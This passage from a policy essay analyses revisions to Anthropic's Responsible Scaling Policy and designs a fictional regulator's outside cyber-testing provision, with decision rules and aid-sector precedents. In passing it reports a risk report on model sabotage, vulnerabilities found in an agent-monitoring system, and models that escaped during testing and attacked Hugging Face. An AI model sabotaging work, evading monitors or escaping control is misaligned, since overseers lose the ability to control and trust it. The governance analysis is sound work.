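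| 3.4 | July 2026 | A narrower research threshold; full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance; Anthropic must disclose that it has removed text | Both |

Anthropic explained every revision, and some of its explanations cite specific evidence. When it wrote version 2.0, it listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. Besides the late tests, it had skipped some basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It had also not designed some tests to show the safety margin that the policy required, because nobody knew how to measure that margin reliably. Anthropic responded by improving how it tracked compliance and by making the policy more flexible. Dropping a requirement that can't be measured is reasonable, but a company that finds a gap between its practice and its policy and then changes the policy has to show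 that the policy was at fault.

For five of the eight revisions, Anthropic also published a *redline*, a copy with every change marked. Versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most, do not have one. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but a list of every commitment removed would be easy to follow.

The log has gaps too. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version broadened this clause to cover any developer that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's log of the "most notable changes" in version 2.0 omits this change. A reader who relied on the log would have missed an early sign that the commitment to pause depended on what competitors did.

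The threshold for AI research has changed most often. Anthropic added it in version 2.0 and split it into two levels in version 2.1. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, which concerned the work of a junior researcher, but said it was increasingly difficult to be sure. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that level. The timing looks bad, although a rewrite of the whole policy must have begun much earlier, and Anthropic did publish a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

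Versions 3.1 and 3.4 then refined the remaining level. Anthropic explained that it meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. It also excluded cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows down. Probably no one could have settled all these ambiguities in 2023, but each clarification also gave the company another chance to change the threshold as its models approached it.

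### The commitment to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

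Williams and Freund came to support the change partly because the alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to use the escape clause. They also value the new safety goals and a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is better and costs about the same.

Besides the risk from Anthropic's own models, Williams and Freund object to the change's possible effect on other companies. Eleven have adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs without adding any disclosure. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective problem should be campaigning harder for regulation to solve it.

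Other critics object that people had relied on the old text. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, collected their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said the policy bound the company. Ruben Bloom, who also works on the forum, recalled hearing in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI, and hearing later that the policy was the reason not to worry. When someone complained online that the conditions for a pause were unclear, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

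Hubinger has since explained that this meant the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. The distinction is correct, since the policy always allowed revision. But people deciding whether to work for a company or support regulating it need to know what it will do when a promise becomes hard to keep. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word. These views are compatible, and the second is a reason for issuers to be careful about what they promise in a document they expect to rewrite.

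*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true. But unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for an outside review, the policy requires one only when a heavily redacted risk report covers a *model* that crosses the threshold. Because Anthropic's statement to investors was about the company's progress, it is unclear whether that requirement now applies.

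On 30 November, nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause does not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a development pause infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down and for a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

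The pause on releases is evidence against the claim that Anthropic would never hold back a product without a binding promise. But a voluntary pause makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company accountable, because Anthropic can decide when the pause has achieved its purpose. Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. His promise is a review trigger for a critic's opinion, and whether it has been met depends on how long the pause lasts.

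### Making a rule easier to update than to weaken

An issuer that can correct a rule quickly can also loosen it quickly. The World Bank used to require board approval for new project objectives, which made it harder for teams to lower their targets quietly but also slowed useful changes.

Publishing reasons is the easiest safeguard, and Anthropic already does it. Its reasons would be more useful if it separated two kinds that version 3.0 mixed together: evidence that a requirement does not reduce risk, and evidence that meeting it would put the company at too great a disadvantage while competitors ignore it. Only the first suggests that the requirement was a mistake. The second may still justify a change, but the risk is unchanged, and readers should be able to see that.

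Advance notice would also give outsiders time to object to a change. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, and California gives developers 30 days after a change to publish it, so neither requires advance notice. An issuer could publish a proposed change 30 days in advance, with an exception for urgent safeguards.

Making a rule harder to weaken than to tighten would address the problem more directly. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose every change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure is the same whether the change weakens or tightens the policy. Anthropic could instead require the trust's consent to any change that removes a safeguard or raises a threshold. It has accepted the principle for its safety goals, saying it will try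 not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also keeps the original wording and target date of goals it has completed or changed, so readers can check what changed.

Somebody still has to decide which changes count as weakening. Version 3.0 removed a limit and added disclosure, and close readers disagree about the balance. The simplest solution is to judge each commitment separately, so that a new report cannot make up for a missing safeguard. A high bar may also lead issuers to write weaker rules to begin with, because they can't easily undo a mistake. Anthropic's three-month testing interval was probably too short, and it would have been a pity if the company had been stuck with it or had never dared to try it.

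The World Bank lets teams loosen a project's targets without hiding the change. Reviewers can rate the project against both the old and new objectives, then weight the ratings by how much the team spent before and after the change. Suppose the measles programme lowered its target after spending 40 percent of its budget, and scored 3 out of 6 against the old target and 5 against the new one. Its rating would be 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, not 5. An AI developer that weakened its policy could likewise report for a year whether each new model would have met the old version. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already lists the changes to the company's policy since the previous report, so this would be a small addition.

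An issuer could also set loosened rules to expire. A relaxed requirement would lapse after six months and the old one would return, unless the issuer renewed the relaxation and published its evidence. Stricter requirements would stay in force until somebody changed them. A company under commercial pressure might renew a relaxation every time, but it would have to sign and date each renewal, so after three or four, anyone could see that it had in effect dropped the old rule.

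## One AI provision taken through the whole cycle

This section follows a fictional provision in an iterative guideline issued by a fictional national regulator. Before a developer releases a model above a set capability threshold, an outside team must spend three weeks testing whether the model can help people carry out cyberattacks, and the developer must respond to the team's findings. All figures without a source are also fictional. The provision resembles existing rules. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the EU's code of practice asks signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with it.

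### Four steps from a test to fewer attacks

The regulator writes down how it expects the provision to work:

1. The outside team finds a serious flaw that the developer missed.
2. The developer fixes the flaw before releasing the model.
3. The fix holds when skilled attackers try to get round it.
4. Fewer people carry out damaging attacks with the model's help.

Some evidence supports step 1. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. But testers also need good access. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they had six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

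Step 2 depends on having enough time before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside testers rarely get access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. A three-week test could end just as the developer was about to release the model, so the regulator requires access six weeks before the planned release, which leaves three weeks for repairs after the test.

Step 4 is the weakest because attackers may switch to another model and nobody can count the attacks that did not happen. The provision also does nothing about models that a developer uses only internally. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped during OpenAI's own testing, before any release.

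### Two indicators and how to game them

The regulator tracks the share of tests that find a serious flaw the developer missed and the share of those flaws that the developer fixes before release. It defines a serious flaw as one that lets a skilled tester get forbidden help with a cyberattack in under 20 hours.

A developer could appear to have missed nothing by submitting a long, vague list of possible weaknesses before the test. The regulator therefore asks for a sealed, dated list with enough detail for someone else to reproduce each flaw, and treats anything vaguer as unknown to the developer. Evaluators might call a minor flaw serious, because their work continues only if outside tests look useful. To check this, a second team regrades the findings from five randomly chosen tests without seeing the original grades.

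A developer could also "fix" a flaw by blocking only the exact prompts that the testers used, so a repair counts only after new testers have tried to get round it. The regulator publishes the number of flaws beside the percentage fixed, since "100 percent fixed" could mean one flaw out of one.

### Who tests, who pays and who decides

The regulator assigns each test to an organisation from an approved panel, and a developer can object only by naming a conflict of interest. The panel will probably be small. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, called the field of outside assessors relatively nascent, with few organisations. Every developer above the threshold pays a levy into a common fund for the evaluators.

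The executive who approves a model's release is responsible for handling the findings and must reply to them publicly within 14 days. In the reply, the executive explains what the developer will do about each flaw, leaving out details that would help attackers. The executive may release the model with a serious flaw unfixed, but must say so, and the regulator can then ask a court to stop the release.

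Real proposals differ on this last power. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an organisation that advocates outside verification, compares several of them. One bill, GAAIA, would let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government an advisory role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how regulators could eventually authorise releases themselves, and could require more tests or safeguards first. These proposals are too new to have a record, and they set rules for when to stop a model but not for when to change the provision itself.

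The head of the regulator is responsible for the decision about the provision and has 60 days after the 20th test to publish that decision. The state's auditors count the results, because the evaluators want the provision to survive and some developers want it to fail.

### The decision rule

The regulator announces in advance that it must rewrite the provision if fewer than two of the first 20 tests lead to a documented change. A *documented change* is a repair or a delay that the developer attributes to the test in writing. A repair must also pass the retest to count.

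At the start, the regulator is 60 percent confident that the provision works. If it does, the regulator expects half of the tests to find a serious flaw and developers to fix 40 percent of those flaws, so each test has a 20 percent chance of leading to a change (0.5 × 0.4). If it doesn't, the regulator expects both rates to be 20 percent, so the chance is 4 percent. The probability of fewer than two changes in 20 tests is (1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹, where *p* is the chance that a test leads to a change. This is about 0.07 if the provision works and 0.81 if it doesn't.

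If 600 of 1,000 such provisions work, about 42 of the 600 would fall short of two changes by bad luck, and about 324 of the 400 that don't work would also fall short. Of the 366 that fall short, 42 work, so if the provision falls short, the regulator's confidence that it works should drop from 60 to about 11 percent. Of the 634 that reach two changes, 558 work, so if the provision reaches two, the regulator's confidence should rise to about 88 percent.

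These averages include one result that barely changes the regulator's confidence. Confidence falls to 4 percent after no changes and 19 percent after one, and rises to 96 percent after three or more. After exactly two it is 58 percent, almost where it began, so a sensible regulator would then run another ten tests. Medical researchers use similar rules for pilot studies, and Wilson et al. (2024) discuss designs with three outcomes instead of a single cut-off. A regulator can also state the rule as a probability, as in IDinsight's example of a minister who would expand a school feeding programme if there were more than a 70 percent chance that its effect was large enough.

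The regulator's assumptions could easily be wrong, so it should publish how the result changes with them.

| Assumption | Confidence after fewer than two changes | Confidence after two or more |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 11% | 88% |
| Initial confidence of 30 percent | 4% | 68% |
| Initial confidence of 90 percent | 43% | 98% |
| A working provision changes 10 percent of models, not 20 | 42% | 83% |
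| A useless one still changes 10 percent, not 4 | 21% | 70% |
| Only 10 tests | 37% | 94% |
| Models come in pairs that always get the same result | 20% | 80% |

Whether a working provision reaches two documented changes depends heavily on how often its tests lead to one. The Belfer Center researchers found a documented response to only 14 percent of significant findings. If developers documented fixes at that rate, and half the tests found a flaw, only 7 percent of tests would lead to a documented change. The provision would then fall short of two changes 59 percent of the time, even if developers were repairing far more flaws without recording it. It therefore has to require developers to document their repairs.

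Twenty tests might also take two years, if five developers each release two such models a year. The regulator could check the results after ten tests and rewrite the provision at once if there had been no changes. This would identify a useless provision after a year in about two-thirds of cases. But the extra check would raise the chance of rewriting a good provision from 7 to 14 percent.

### When few changes mean success

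If developers fix flaws because they know a test is coming, the testers find nothing, and the count does not show whether the testing succeeded in this way or failed.

Suppose the regulator divides its 60 percent confidence into 40 percent that the provision works through the testers' findings and 20 percent that it works by making developers prepare. If a provision that works through preparation also leads to a change in only 4 percent of tests, then after fewer than two changes the regulator should still be 37 percent confident that the provision works, not 11. Most of that confidence would rest on preparation. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the expected results are the same whether the provision works through preparation or doesn't work at all.

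The regulator needs different evidence. It could ask developers for dated records of the flaws they fixed in the months before each test, and compare them with records from before the provision began. It could also look at models just below the threshold, which face no outside test. If developers fix three times as many serious flaws in tested models, preparation for the test is a plausible explanation, although developers probably also take more care with their most capable models. The earlier records would help separate these explanations, but developers may keep better records once the regulator asks for them.

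### How rules fixed in advance have fared

In the World Bank's *Do Development Projects Need Stopping Rules?*, David McKenzie observed that researchers sometimes stop drug trials early because the drug works very well or not at all. He had never read of a development field experiment that stopped early for success or harm. A project's effects may take years to appear, researchers often do only one or two follow-up surveys, and nobody can take back a training course. A stopping rule suits an AI test provision better, because every release produces a result and the regulator can change the provision for the next model. Even in medicine, targets vary widely. Herbert (2019) found that trials usually specify their targets well, but argued that researchers should justify them, especially the low ones.

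Aid has come closest to such rules by funding programmes in stages. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, used to approve grants for five years but review them after two, when its board could end them. Aidspan's *The Fund's First 124 Phase 2 Renewals* reports that the Fund's staff rated 27 of the first 124 grants inadequate or unacceptable. The board ended two. It let one of the two unacceptable grants continue, with conditions, and ended a South African grant that had a slightly better rating. The ratings clearly did not decide which grants ended, though there can be good reasons to continue a poorly rated grant, since ending it may interrupt patients' treatment.

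Fan, Duran and colleagues (2013), in *Grant Performance and Payments at the Global Fund*, studied 508 grants. Those with better ratings were more likely to receive any money in the second phase, but ratings did not predict how much. The amount depends heavily on the size of the original grant, so this is a weak test of whether the Fund cut budgets. The more worrying finding for anyone designing a decision rule is that outsiders could not reproduce the ratings, because staff used discretion and the underlying data were not available.

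The World Bank tried stricter triggers. From 1997 to 2013 it offered loans in phases, and a country had to meet conditions fixed at the start before it could get the next loan. The Bank's *Multiphase Programmatic Approach* (2017) concluded that these triggers were often too rigid or became inappropriate over time. Projects under these loans also did worse overall than standalone ones. The Bank was arguing for a replacement without triggers, so it had reason to stress the faults of the old loans. At the Inter-American Development Bank, similar loans earned about the same ratings as others, but demand for them still collapsed, partly because other loans needed less paperwork. The World Bank's new programmes have no triggers. The Independent Evaluation Group reported in 2025 that lessons from one phase of these programmes do inform the next, but that evidence of greater adaptation remains limited.

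Triggers that staff can change tend to get weaker. The Inter-American Development Bank also lends in series to support policy reforms, and sets provisional conditions for the later loans. The Evaluation Cooperation Group reports that the bank's evaluators looked at 28 series and found that about half of these conditions had changed. The bank had weakened 14 percent of the conditions in second loans and 19 percent in third loans, and strengthened only about 5 percent. By a later count, 36 of the 95 series that had ended had stopped early.

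USAID's Development Innovation Ventures has the most encouraging record. It gave small grants for pilots, larger ones for rigorous tests and the largest for expanding ideas that had passed those tests. By 2022 it had made 252 awards from 11,762 applications, according to USAID (2022). The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that nine of the fund's first 41 innovations reached more than a million people. Five of those nine had good data, and their benefits alone exceeded $17 for each dollar spent on all 41. Michael Kremer, one of the fund's founders, helped produce the estimate, and nobody has compared the fund with one that did not award grants in stages. The fund closed when the government dismantled USAID, and a private successor opened in February 2026, the Center for Global Development reports.

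Some funders have stopped supporting programmes after disappointing evidence. *How RCTs inform scaling decisions* (Chomitz, 2024) reviews the first five investments that the Global Innovation Fund tied to randomised trials. One trial, of small payments to encourage child immunisation in Pakistan, helped persuade donors and the government to expand the programme. Three had disappointing results, and one never took place. The fund declined to keep supporting a programme against HIV in Botswana after weak early results, but the programme expanded anyway.

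Another of the disappointing trials tested No Lean Season, which helped poor farm workers in Bangladesh travel for work between harvests. Evidence Action, the charity that ran it, had vowed to shut down programmes that did not work, according to WJCT (2019). In 2017 it issued loans to more than 40,000 labourers and found limited impact, Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* explains. It suspected faults in how the loans were delivered and planned another trial, but ended the programme after breaking with its local partner. The charity kept its vow, but might not have done so on the trial results alone.

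Drawing on these cases, the fictional regulator publishes each finding, reply and retest result so that anyone can repeat the count. It can amend the decision rule only during the first ten tests, and must publish its reasons. It promises to rewrite the provision, possibly in a stricter form, rather than end it. That promise is easier to keep, and developers who want to be rid of the tests would otherwise gain by keeping the count low.

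### What the tests cost

For each test, a developer might spend 40 hours negotiating a contract, 50 describing its safety procedures, 30 preparing the sealed list, 40 answering questions and 20 writing its reply, a total of 180 hours. Three evaluators working for three weeks would spend 360 hours, plus 60 on the report and 40 on the retest. Together, the two sides would spend 640 hours per test, which at $150 an hour comes to $96,000, or about $1.9 million for 20 tests. A developer above the threshold can afford this, but a delayed release could cost it far more, so the testers should start while the developer's own tests are still running.

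The regulator can drop some of the paperwork. *Enabling Stage Based Learning* (2024), a guide from Innovations for Poverty Action, notes that aid organisations often struggle with funders' heavy reporting requirements. For each document, the regulator can ask which decision would change without it. The description of safety procedures fails this test, because it feeds neither indicator and developers already publish similar material. A standard contract, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also suggests, might cut the negotiation to 10 hours. The developer would then spend 100 hours instead of 180. The regulator has to keep the sealed list and the retest, because without them it could not trust either indicator.

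### After the twentieth test

Suppose only one of the 20 tests leads to a documented change. The regulator must then rewrite the provision and can use the provision's two indicators to judge where the fault probably lies.

If the testers found serious flaws in nine models and developers fixed only one of those models, the testing works but developers' replies are not leading to fixes. The regulator could require access ten weeks before release instead of six, or ask the legislature for the power to delay releases. If the testers found a flaw in only one model, either they are missing flaws or there are few to find. To learn which, the regulator can ask developers to plant a known weakness in a copy of a model. If the testers miss it, they need more time, better access or more skill.

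If they find the planted flaws, and the developers' records show many more repairs than before the provision, preparation is the more likely explanation. The regulator could then test half of the new models, chosen by lottery six weeks before release. Developers would still have to prepare, and the testing would cost half as much. But at five tests a year, the next 20 would take four years, so the regulator would have to judge the new version mainly by the developers' repair records. It would have to decide how to interpret those records before the first lottery.
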